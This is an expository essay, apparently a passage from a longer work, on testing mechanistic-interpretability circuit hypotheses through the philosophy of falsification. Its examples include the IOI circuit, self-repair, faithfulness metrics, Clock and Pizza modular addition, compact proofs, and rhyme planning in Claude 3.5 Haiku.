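*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* describes three common problems with features found this way. Some features are non-specific, meaning that steering them changes several behaviours at once. Others are inconsistent, and the same intervention works on some inputs but fails on similar ones. The choice of feature may also be underdetermined, because several features affect the same behaviour and the evidence doesn't show which one the model normally uses.

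Labels can be underdetermined too. The same paper describes a hypothetical model that translates English into Spanish, whose training data includes male doctors but no female doctors and no other men. One neuron determines whether the model writes the masculine "el". The neuron's label could be "doctor", which would suggest a biased model, or "male", which would not. Both labels fit every example in the training data, and both predict that changing the neuron will change whether the model writes "el".

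Hu and colleagues recommend working out what else an intervention should and should not change under each account. For the translation model, sentences about female doctors and male nurses would distinguish the two labels without any steering. An intervention could also distinguish them if the model had to translate an additional sentence about where the person works. Changing the neuron should affect that translation if the neuron represents "doctor", but not if it represents "male".

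## What a failed test refutes

No prediction about a network follows from a circuit hypothesis alone. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that physicists always derive predictions from a hypothesis together with other assumptions, for example about how their instruments work. When a prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but one cannot tell which by logic alone.

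### The assumptions behind an ablation test

Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the three Name Movers supply the right name in the IOI task, and let $O$ be the prediction that knocking them out removes most of GPT-2 Small's logit difference. To get from $H$ to $O$, a researcher needs at least four auxiliary assumptions:

- $A_1$: the ablation does no unrelated damage that distorts the result.
- $A_2$: the rest of the network does not compensate for the loss.
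- $A_3$: the prompts engage the mechanism.
- $A_4$: the metric captures the behaviour.

The inference from a failed prediction is then

$$(H \land A_1 \land A_2 \land A_3 \land A_4) \Rightarrow O, \quad \neg O \quad \therefore \quad \neg H \lor \neg A_1 \lor \neg A_2 \lor \neg A_3 \lor \neg A_4$$

When Wang and colleagues ran this experiment, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They kept $H$ and gave up $A_2$.

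A false assumption can also let a false hypothesis pass. Unrelated damage makes irrelevant heads look important when an experimenter knocks them out, just as it makes a correct circuit look inadequate when the circuit runs alone.

A failed test counts more strongly against $H$ when the test's assumptions are more likely to hold. Suppose $H$ starts with a probability of 0.5, a false $H$ fails the test 95% of the time, and a true $H$ fails exactly when at least one of four independent assumptions is false. If each assumption has a 95% chance of holding, a true $H$ fails about 19% of the time, and a failed test lowers the probability of $H$ to 0.16. If each has only a 70% chance, a true $H$ fails about 76% of the time, and a failed test lowers the probability only to 0.44.

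### Scores that depend on the method

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compares the patching methods of seven earlier studies and finds that no two are the same. It then retests the IOI circuit with different methods. Wang and colleagues had obtained a faithfulness score of 87% by mean-ablating whole heads, averaging over about seven prompts per template.

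| Change to the method | Effect on the share of the logit difference recovered |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% at the circuit's own token positions |
| Use resample instead of mean ablation | Lower, though the difference was significant only for whole heads |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Compute the mean from more prompts | Higher |
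| Use prompts that name the giver first | Higher than with the receiver first |
| Average the percentages for each prompt | Much higher |

Some methods gave scores above 100% and others gave scores below 0%. The last change can have a large effect. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The circuit's average is 89% of the model's. But the circuit recovers 75% on the first prompt and 200% on the second, and those percentages average 138%. A few prompts where the model's logit difference is near zero can dominate an average of percentages. Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

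These results don't refute the 87% figure because, as Miller and colleagues argue, the ablation partly defines the task. Wang and colleagues' mean ablation preserves the information that some name should come next, so it tests only how the circuit chooses between the names. Zero ablation removes that information too, so the circuit must also include whatever determines that a name is needed. A set of heads could therefore be the correct circuit for the task defined by mean ablation but not for the one defined by zero ablation.

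A failed test can mislead, as happened with a Tracr network whose design is known. The network computes the proportion of "x" tokens, and one of its connections carries only token positions, which are the same for every prompt. Resample ablation replaces this information with an identical copy, so the connection appears useless, whereas zero ablation deletes it and makes the connection appear necessary. Conmy and colleagues tested three automated search methods, all based on resample ablation, against the circuit that zero ablation requires, and none recovered it fully. Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit that resample ablation requires, and adjusted two of the methods to score connections rather than heads. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly, so much of the original failure came from the choice of reference circuit.

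Methods of corrupting prompts cause similar problems. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) either added random noise to the model's encoding of the repeated name or replaced that name with the other one. It then restored one head at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. Neither corruption detected more than one of the three Name Movers, whether the metric was probability or logit difference. Anyone who treated this as a test of the Name Mover hypothesis would have rejected at least two of the heads.

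The noise also made head 0.10, a duplicate detector, look harmful when Zhang and Nanda measured probability or KL divergence, but replacing the name did not. The head normally attends to the first occurrence of the repeated name. This pattern largely disappeared under noise, probably because the head reads the corrupted encoding directly. The choice of metric also affected the results when they replaced the name, since the logit difference detected both Negative Name Movers and probability detected only one. A probability already close to zero can't fall much further, so it may barely show the effect of a head that makes the right answer less likely.

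Biologists have encountered the problem of unrelated damage in animals. Hu and colleagues describe experiments in which silencing one brain region immediately stopped zebra finches from singing, although birds with permanent damage to that region later recovered their song. The sudden loss had disrupted regions further along the pathway. Ablations of trained networks are also sudden, because the network has no chance to relearn.

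### Networks that compensate

The compensation that Wang and colleagues found is called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it by comparing a head's direct effect with the drop in the right token's logit when the head is ablated. The direct effect is what the head's own output adds to that logit. If the direct effect is 0.5 and ablation lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3.

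McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter version of the Chinchilla language model. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. When they ablated attention layers in the middle of the network this way, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before. The rest came from MLPs that normally lower the logit of the model's preferred token and now lowered it less.

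Even 70% compensation does not completely hide an important component, because one with a direct effect of 1 would still show an effect of about 0.3. But researchers cannot correct for compensation by scaling up every ablation result by a fixed factor. Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads on ordinary text in several model families and found that self-repair varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the original effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

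Some self-repair involves no reaction by any other head or MLP. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller too, and the division amplifies everything that remains:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

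Here $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If the logit is 15, $\Delta\text{DE}$ is −0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. Experimenters can remove this source of compensation by freezing the scaling factor at its original value.

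Other variation comes from the ablation itself. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, describe any replacement of an activation as a dose of the signal that activation carries. A dose of +1 leaves the signal intact, 0 removes it and −1 inverts it. When Name Mover 9.6 is mean-ablated, the typical dose is close to 0, but the dose lies outside the range from −1 to +1 on 40% of prompt pairs, compared with 8% for Name Mover 9.9. Mean-ablating both heads therefore removes different amounts of signal on different prompts, without the experimenter choosing this.

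Ahmad and colleagues also found that rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation in four larger models tested on classifying statements as true or false. Their task and measure differ from Rushing and Nanda's, so the two estimates don't necessarily conflict, but a researcher can't assume that either applies to a new circuit.

### Legitimate and ad hoc revisions

Duhem's point seems to allow researchers to keep any hypothesis by blaming a failed test on an auxiliary assumption. Popper accepted the logic but added a rule that researchers may introduce an auxiliary assumption only if it makes the whole system more testable. He rejected changes that only remove the conflict with the evidence, calling them ad hoc.

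The rescue that began the search for Neptune met this rule. Adams and Le Verrier kept Newton's theory and gave up only the assumption that no unknown planet was disturbing Uranus. Le Verrier later tried to explain Mercury's orbit in the same way, with a planet he called Vulcan. This rescue was equally testable and therefore legitimate, but it failed because astronomers never found Vulcan.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos, a colleague of Popper's, applied a similar standard to whole series of theories. He called a research programme progressive if its revisions predict new facts and some of those predictions succeed, and degenerating if its revisions only accommodate known failures. He was more tolerant of failure than Popper and thought scientists could reasonably protect a programme's central claims from refutation while it remained progressive.

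### The backup heads as a hard case

The Name Mover experiment refuted one version of the IOI hypothesis, that GPT-2 Small needs the three Name Mover heads to do the task. Appealing to compensation can't defend this version, because a network that compensates for losing the heads doesn't need them. Adding the backup heads to the hypothesis preserved a different claim, that the Name Movers do most of the copying when the network is intact.

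Wang and colleagues risked little by adding the new heads. They chose the eight with the largest direct effect after the knockout, so they already knew that these heads had an effect in that condition. But their description and explanation of the heads had further consequences that they and others could test.

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The backups copy names as the Name Movers do | Four of the eight closely resemble Name Movers; two copy both names equally, one favours the repeated name, and one seems to track the subjects of clauses |
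| With the backups included, the circuit behaves like the model under further knockouts | It did under random and class-wise knockouts, but not under the greedy search |
| Compensation results from dropout | A model trained without dropout also compensates |
| The backups copy names only when the Name Movers are missing | They also copy names on some ordinary text, and most of those tested respond gradually as the Name Movers' signal weakens |

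Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 might have developed backup components because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. This was a good conjecture in Popper's sense, because anyone could test it by looking for self-repair in a model trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in such a model and concluded that they had disproved the explanation. Their result refutes the general claim that self-repair requires dropout, but dropout may still have contributed to it in GPT-2.

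Rushing and Nanda found that the backups sometimes move names on general text, which is evidence against the fourth prediction. The backups also began to move names when the researchers gave them the residual stream that the Name Movers normally read. The heads therefore seem to have been able to move names all along, but ordinary IOI prompts don't trigger this behavior. $A_3$ also fails here, because a researcher who tested the heads only on those prompts would wrongly conclude that they can't move names.

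Ahmad and colleagues tested more directly whether the backups switch on. They varied the signal from Name Movers 9.6 and 9.9 in 300 pairs of IOI prompts and measured each later head's contribution to the right answer. A spare that switches on should stay at its normal level until most of the signal is gone. But for seven of the ten heads they could test, the contribution was close to a straight line,

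$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose and "own" is the head's contribution when the dose is 0. The slope $\gamma$ was negative for all seven, so each contributed more to the right answer as the signal weakened. The researchers fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and only then ran doses of +½ and −½. Of 40 new averages, 38 lay within two standard errors of the predictions. The new doses lie between the fitted ones, so a gently curved response might have passed too, but an abrupt switch probably would not.

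Four of the six original backups that this experiment could test followed such lines, and the other two showed no clear response. The slopes of those four sum to about −0.25, whereas head 10.7, a Negative Name Mover, alone has a slope of −0.89. Much of the apparent backup behaviour may therefore come from a head that normally writes against the correct name and does so less as the Name Movers' signal weakens.

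By Lakatos's standard, adding the backup heads was progressive, though mostly because other researchers went on to test the idea. Their tests confirmed that later heads compensate but undermined the description of these heads as spares. The greedy search results still count against the claim that the 26 heads are the complete mechanism, and adding the backups doesn't resolve that problem.

Ahmad and colleagues' explanation of one exception is a cleaner example of a legitimate rescue. As they reduced the dose, the contribution of head 11.10 fell and then rose, and a straight line explained only 41% of the variation. They proposed that 11.10 receives the Name Movers' signal mostly through head 10.7, which was free to change during the experiment. If so, controlling 10.7 along with the Name Movers should make the response more linear. When they did this, the line explained 97% of the variation.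 The slope for 11.10 nearly quadrupled, while the slopes for the other heads stayed between 0.73 and 1.08 times their earlier values. This test covered only one head, but the proposal could easily have failed it.

### Replies that would excuse any result

Some replies to a failed test fit every outcome. If knocking out a circuit has little effect, its defenders can say the mechanism is distributed. If the circuit works on some prompts and fails on others, they can say it is context-dependent. Either explanation may be true, but it predicts nothing until someone names the other components or the contexts in which the circuit works.

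The claim that the mechanism is distributed can be tested if it specifies which additional heads contribute to the behaviour. Removing those heads together with the circuit should then destroy the behaviour, while removing the same number of other heads should not. Similarly, the claim that the mechanism is context-dependent can be tested if it specifies the contexts. For example, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that romantic contexts activate parts of GPT-2 outside the IOI circuit. If so, the circuit should perform badly on new prompts with romantic contexts.

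Self-repair is now so well documented that it could become an excuse of the same kind. A researcher whose ablation has no effect can always say that the network compensated. But if later components hid a head's contribution to the output, the effect should reappear when those components are frozen at their original values. If it doesn't, that explanation fails. Ahmad and colleagues also cite a method by Gong and colleagues that searches for backups by removing the main components and measuring how much more the remaining ones then matter. Rushing and Nanda note, though only anecdotally, that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be subject to self-repair, so the excuse is less plausible for them.

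Researchers can check the other assumptions by repeating the test with a different ablation, different prompts and a different metric. If the prediction fails every time, blaming a separate assumption for each failure becomes less plausible. This works only if they choose the variations in advance and report all the results. Miller and colleagues' scores varied so much that someone who chose the method afterwards would have a good chance of finding one under which the circuit passes.

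### How far a circuit may fall short

Taken literally, the claim that the 26 heads account for all of GPT-2 Small's performance on the IOI task is false, because 13% of the logit difference is missing. Circuits in trained language models almost always fall short to some degree, so a standard that counted any shortfall as a refutation would reject nearly all of them. An approximate claim needs a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

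$$|F(M) - F(C)| \le \varepsilon\,F(M)$$

With a score of 87%, the IOI circuit fails if $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and passes if it is 0.2. Researchers have to fix the tolerance before the test, as they would when registering a prediction, because choosing it after seeing the score would let them decide the result. The formula uses the absolute difference, so scores far above 100% also count as failures. The high scores that Miller and colleagues obtained by ablating connections are therefore evidence against the circuit. They suggest that it omits parts that normally reduce the logit difference.

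Popper faced a similar difficulty with statistical hypotheses. No series of coin tosses strictly contradicts the hypothesis that a coin is fair, because even a hundred heads in a row has some probability. He concluded that scientists can refute such hypotheses only if they adopt a rule that treats sufficiently improbable results as forbidden. He also required the improbable result to be reproducible, so that one freak sample would not be enough.

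Suppose the hypothesis is that a circuit gives the same answer as the full model on at least 90% of prompts. If the true rate is exactly 90%, a test on 100 new prompts will find 85 or fewer agreements about 7% of the time, and 80 or fewer about 0.2% of the time. Researchers who had decided to treat results with a probability below 1% as forbidden would keep the hypothesis after 85 agreements, but would reject it after 80 if a second sample gave a similar result.

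This test uses two limits. The 90% is part of the hypothesis and determines how much disagreement the hypothesis allows. The 1% is part of the test and determines how readily the researchers will attribute a result to chance. More data doesn't help anyone choose the 90%, but it reduces the role of chance and allows a more precise claim. Estimating a rate near 90% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 140 prompts. Narrowing that to within 2 points takes about 860.

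A reasonable tolerance depends partly on what the claim is for. A circuit that recovers 87% on average may be good enough to show where a behaviour mainly comes from, but not to guarantee what the model will do on a particular prompt. For the second purpose, the hypothesis should also limit how many prompts the circuit may get badly wrong. Even the middle half of the scores Miller and colleagues measured for the IOI circuit spanned up to 50 percentage points.

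The tolerance also has to allow for measurement error. One way to estimate this error is to build a network in which some parts are known to be irrelevant to the task, then ablate those parts. If ablating them lowers the score by 5%, a test with a 2% tolerance would reject correct circuits.

Finally, the threshold should be one that rival circuits are unlikely to reach, but for some pairs of rivals no such threshold exists. The naive IOI circuit matched the model's average logit difference at least as closely as the full circuit did, so it would pass any faithfulness threshold that the full circuit passes.

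## Circuit hypotheses that made risky predictions

Researchers have used some circuit hypotheses to rebuild part of a network by hand, to give a network an ability it lacked, and to predict which inputs a network would get wrong. Background knowledge alone gave little reason to expect these successes, so they corroborate the hypotheses more strongly than a high faithfulness score that a rival circuit can match.

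### Curve detectors rebuilt by hand

Early circuit research studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. At the time, researchers disagreed about whether its neurons represented meaningful properties of images. *Curve Detectors* explains that curves made a good test case because curve detectors are only a modest step beyond the edge detectors that most researchers already accepted, and because artificial curves are easy to generate.

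In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) proposed that InceptionV1 builds its curve neurons out of simpler detectors for lines and edges. If their account includes every essential step, someone following it should be able to write a working curve detector. Chris Olah, a co-author, wrote a small program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers without copying them from InceptionV1. These artificial neurons responded to synthetic curves with a range of radii and orientations much as InceptionV1's curve neurons did.

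If the account had missed a step, neurons built from it would probably not have detected curves, so this was a risky test of whether the algorithm works. It was a weaker test of whether InceptionV1 uses that algorithm, because there may be other ways to build a curve detector. The artificial neurons also handled colours and textures poorly, so the account left out something that the natural neurons do.

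### Induction heads and a change of architecture

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, might also provide most of a language model's in-context learning. In-context learning is the model's ability to predict text better as it reads more of it, which they measured as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text.

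In models with at least two layers, this difference grew abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, and induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models showed neither change. But the two changes could have had a common cause, so the researchers looked for a way to shift the timing of one and see whether the timing of the other shifted too.

To continue "AB … A" with B, an induction head has to find a token that came just after an earlier A. In a standard transformer, a token's key in the first layer contains no information about the token before it, so an earlier head must first copy that information forward. This is why induction heads need two layers. Olsson and colleagues removed the need by mixing each key with the previous one:

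$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Each head learns its own $\alpha$, and $\sigma(\alpha)$ is between 0 and 1. If induction heads are the main mechanism, one-layer models with these "smeared" keys should show the abrupt improvement, and deeper models might show it sooner. If induction heads are one of several major causes, some of the improvement in deeper models should come early and the rest at the usual time.

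As predicted, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. The first prediction was especially risky because no ordinary one-layer model had shown much of this ability. Still, smeared keys would help any mechanism that needs to know the preceding token. The researchers also warn that larger models may use additional mechanisms or change mechanism later in training.

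The evidence in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" is strongest for small models without MLPs, where knocking out the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. The paper has no ablations for its largest models. It does describe heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that copied random sequences and also matched words across English, French and German. These heads were chosen as examples, so they show only that such heads can do more than literal copying.

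Later work supports the narrow hypothesis better than the broad one. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found a fairly simple weight structure behind induction heads and proved that, for a simplified task and architecture, training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) trained models to infer a task from examples, and the models acquired this ability in several phases, each with a different circuit. This is evidence against treating the single phase change as typical of all in-context learning.

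### Sentences designed to mislead GPT-2

Mentioning Mary a second time made GPT-2 Small err more often, as the IOI algorithm predicts. Wang and colleagues also report that the second mention lowered the average logit difference from 3.55 to 1.23, while an extra mention of John in the same place raised it slightly, to 3.64.

The experiment tests the algorithm more than the circuit. Any model that outputs the less frequently mentioned name would make the same errors, whichever heads it used. Wang and colleagues also observed that the S-Inhibition Heads attend to the extra "Mary", as expected if these heads cause the errors. A direct test would be to block that attention and check whether the errors disappear.

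### Modular addition as rotation

Small networks trained on arithmetic allow stricter tests because researchers can check every possible input. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. For *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised these pairs but learned to answer the others only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

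According to Nanda and colleagues, the network represents each number as an angle and adds the angles. For a frequency $k$, the number $a$ becomes the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The network stores the sine and cosine of this angle. If $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are the angles of the two inputs, it combines their sines and cosines by identities such as

$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\sin\varphi$$

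It then gives each possible answer $c$ a logit close to

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

Every cosine in this sum reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. With one frequency, the closest wrong answer would score 0.998, so the network would hardly separate the two. Different frequencies have different closest wrong answers, so adding their cosines makes the right answer stand out. This network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

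If the account is right, the rest of the logits should be unnecessary. Nanda and colleagues split the logits into waves and removed all but those at these five frequencies, and the loss fell by 70%. Removing any one of the five raised the loss considerably. Keeping only the ten directions in the MLP's activations that carry the sines and cosines halved the loss. Removing just those ten directions raised it to 5.27, worse than random guessing among the 113 answers.

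Most ablations damage a network, so given background knowledge, removing so much was unlikely to improve it. But the researchers had identified the five frequencies from the same network's weights, and they had no further inputs on which to test them. Earlier states of the network during training provided fresher evidence.

Nanda and colleagues applied the frequencies from the finished network to snapshots taken throughout training. The loss using only those frequencies began to fall before the network suddenly improved on unseen pairs. The loss on the training pairs without those frequencies rose between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, so the network was coming to rely on them well before the sudden improvement. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not predict when that improvement will happen.

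### A second algorithm for the same task

The Mechanistic Validity project's *Case Studies* gives the Fourier account its highest verdict, "validated", but only for toy networks. Even then, the account does not apply to every toy network that adds. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two similar transformers to add modulo 59. Model B had ordinary attention, while Model A's attention weights were constant. Both arranged the numbers in circles, which on its own would have suggested that they used the same mechanism.

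Nanda and colleagues found an algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock, that multiplies the coordinates of the two inputs. If a model uses the Clock, a small change to the first number's vector should usually affect a logit differently from the same change to the second number's vector. On a measure where 1 means that the effects always match, Model B scored 0.33, but Model A scored 0.99, which contradicts this prediction.

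Zhong and colleagues proposed that Model A uses a different algorithm, the Pizza, which averages the two vectors:

$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\!\left(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The direction of the average depends on the sum of the numbers, but its length depends on their difference. The resulting logit is

$$Q_{abc} = \left|\cos\!\left(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

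The Clock's logit lacks the first factor. On a clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Each pair averages to the centre, so the Pizza cannot distinguish the two pairs, even though their sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs should still cause errors.

This gave the researchers a crucial test. They restricted each model to a single circle and looked at where it failed. Model A's accuracy dropped to zero at certain differences between the inputs, as the Pizza predicts, while Model B's accuracy did not depend on the difference. Model A got 32.8% of all pairs right with one circle and 91.4% with three, since each circle works at some of the differences where the others fail.

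The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in Model A's logits on each isolated circle, while the Clock formula explained about 75%. Had nobody proposed the Pizza, 75% might have looked like reasonable support for the Clock. The Clock also did not explain why the right answer's logit in Model B varied with the sum of the inputs. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the last step of the algorithm is imperfect. This is an auxiliary assumption that needs its own test.

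These results refute the hypothesis that networks trained on modular addition generally use the Clock, but not the claim that Nanda and colleagues' network uses it. Changing a network's width or the strength of its attention can switch it abruptly from one algorithm to the other. Some networks run several imperfect Pizzas in parallel, and others use neither algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks both approximate the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. If so, the two accounts agree at a more abstract level but still conflict about the steps inside any one network.

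### New architectures and new operations in 2026

The Fourier account's prediction also held in a very different kind of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, to add numbers shown as pictures. The model grokked the task and encoded the pictures as periodic features, which it combined using the same trigonometric identities. Nothing about an image generator made this result likely in advance. The detailed evidence comes from the simplest setting, in which every number has only one picture, so it is less informative about networks that must also recognise varied images.

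*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reported that networks trained on modular multiplication use all frequencies equally, whereas the addition network relied on a few. This looked like a failure of the hypothesis, but *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traced the result to the method of analysis, which had looked for waves over the numbers in their usual order.

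For multiplication modulo a prime, it is more natural to order the numbers by exponent, as powers of a single number. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, their product is $3^5$, which is 5. Multiplying the numbers is therefore equivalent to adding their exponents. When *The Discrete-Log Clock* looked for waves over the exponents, the representation again used only a few frequencies and the neurons fell into clear groups.

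This saved the Fourier account by changing an auxiliary assumption. The change was not ad hoc, because it implied that the frequencies would be few in one particular order, and they could easily have been just as spread out there. The earlier description, on which the network used every frequency, had ruled out very little about how the network multiplies.

### Group operations and tests that a false account passes

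Addition modulo a number is one example of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements. Another is $S_5$, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where the rule is to perform one rearrangement after another. Two teams studied networks trained on such groups and disagreed about which algorithm the networks had learned.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that the network represents each element as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. Stander and colleagues (2024) proposed that it uses cosets, the equal-sized blocks formed when a smaller group inside the main one divides up the elements. For example, the 24 rearrangements that move object 1 to place 3 form one block. On their account, each neuron is nearly inactive when the answer belongs to its block. Otherwise it is active and favours the elements outside that block, and enough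 neurons together leave one candidate.

Stander and colleagues tested the coset account with several interventions, and the results agreed with it. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) repeated these interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group contains no smaller group that could divide it into useful blocks, so the coset account must be false for these networks.

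| Intervention | Accuracy on $S_5$ | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two inputs' embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |

Replacing the network's activation function with an absolute value also lowered the loss in both cases. Every intervention had the same kind of effect whether or not the coset account could be true. The tests were therefore not severe by Mayo's criterion, even though some of the effects were large.

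### Compact proofs

Wu and colleagues therefore used a different test, which Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. The test uses an explanation of a network to prove that the network gives the correct answer on at least a certain share of all inputs. The proof is compact if it takes much less computation than checking every input.

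Gross and colleagues trained small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Running a network on all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs proves its exact accuracy without explaining how it works. Their explanation is that the network's one attention head attends much more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. A proof can use this explanation to check a few difficult cases in place of many easier ones.

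| Basis of the proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Separate the network's main paths, then check each | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

A poor explanation gives a poor bound because the proof must use the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that replaces the unexplained parts with the values that would hurt performance most. One of their shortcuts treats attention as depending on a single direction, which represents the size of the number. The bounds were tighter for networks where this was more accurate, even when the proofs were equally long.

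For the group networks, Wu and colleagues constructed the proof in four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find the smallest lead that the right answer has over any wrong answer in the idealised network.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network's logits could reduce that lead.
4. Count the inputs on which the lead is larger than the possible reduction.

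If the right answer leads by 8 and the real network could reduce that lead by at most 5, the real network must be right. If the explanation describes the weights so loosely that the reduction could be 20, the proof guarantees nothing, even if the network never makes a mistake. A false explanation cannot inflate the result, because the third step uses the real weights.

The coset account gave a lower bound of 0% on accuracy for every network tested. It does not specify exact weight values, and the possible reductions in the correct answer's lead over other answers were far larger than the lead itself. Chughtai and colleagues' account does not explain the network's non-linear step. Wu and colleagues report that they could not get a useful bound from the earlier explanations alone.

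Their own account adds a detail that both teams had missed. The matrices permute a small set of vectors, and each neuron's weights come from a pair of these vectors. For $S_5$, a common set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. This structure explains why the neurons showed both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern. It also implies that the right answer leads by the same margin for every pair of inputs, so checking the idealised network in the proof takes only a single run.

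Wu and colleagues tried this on 100 networks trained on $S_5$. For 45 of them the proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy, and it took about a third of the time needed to check every input. The average bound was 50.4%, because most of the other networks got a bound near zero. Many of these did not fit the account. In some, for example, a vector that should have been the same across neurons varied. Excluding all the misfits raised the average to 91.7%, but the researchers identified them while investigating the poor bounds, so 50.4% is the fairer score for the original hypothesis.

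The account also explained why networks learn one of the two four-dimensional matrix representations of $S_5$ much more often than the other, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The more common one needs a set of at least five vectors, and therefore 25 neurons, while the other needs ten vectors and 100 neurons. The difference in frequency was already known, as Mercury's orbit was before general relativity, but the account had no free parameter to adjust to it, because the sizes of the sets follow from the mathematics of the group.

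A bound of zero is much weaker evidence against an explanation than a high bound is for one. Turning an informal explanation into a proof requires choices, and Wu and colleagues concede that some of theirs may have been needlessly pessimistic about the coset account. They see proofs and interventions as complementary, since a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation and a failed intervention can be strong evidence against one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that judging explanations by proofs also favors simpler ones, because they allow shorter proofs.

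Compact proofs are hard to use on larger networks mainly because worst-case errors compound. Gross and colleagues found that small unexplained errors in several matrices could, in the worst case, add up to an error orders of magnitude larger than the actual one. A proof has to allow for that case unless researchers can explain why the errors do not combine that way.

### Planned rhymes in a large model

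For large language models, researchers have relied mainly on interventions. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, using attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. The features come from a replacement model, in which transcoders replace the original MLPs.

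In one example, the model was given the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". In the graph, a feature for "rabbit" was active at the end of the first line, before the model had begun the second. The researchers inferred that the model had planned the rhyme. If so, changing that feature at the line break should change both the ending and the words leading up to it. When they suppressed "rabbit", the new line ended in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green" as well, the model wrote a line that led naturally to "green".

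The rival hypothesis is that the model improvises and chooses a rhyme only at the last word. If so, an intervention at the line break should not produce a sentence that leads up to a new ending. A strong enough intervention might make a model output "green" anyway, so the coherent sentence before it is better evidence of planning than the word itself. The example does not show how often the model plans in ordinary writing.

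Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, so they are weak evidence of how well the method would work on a randomly chosen prompt.

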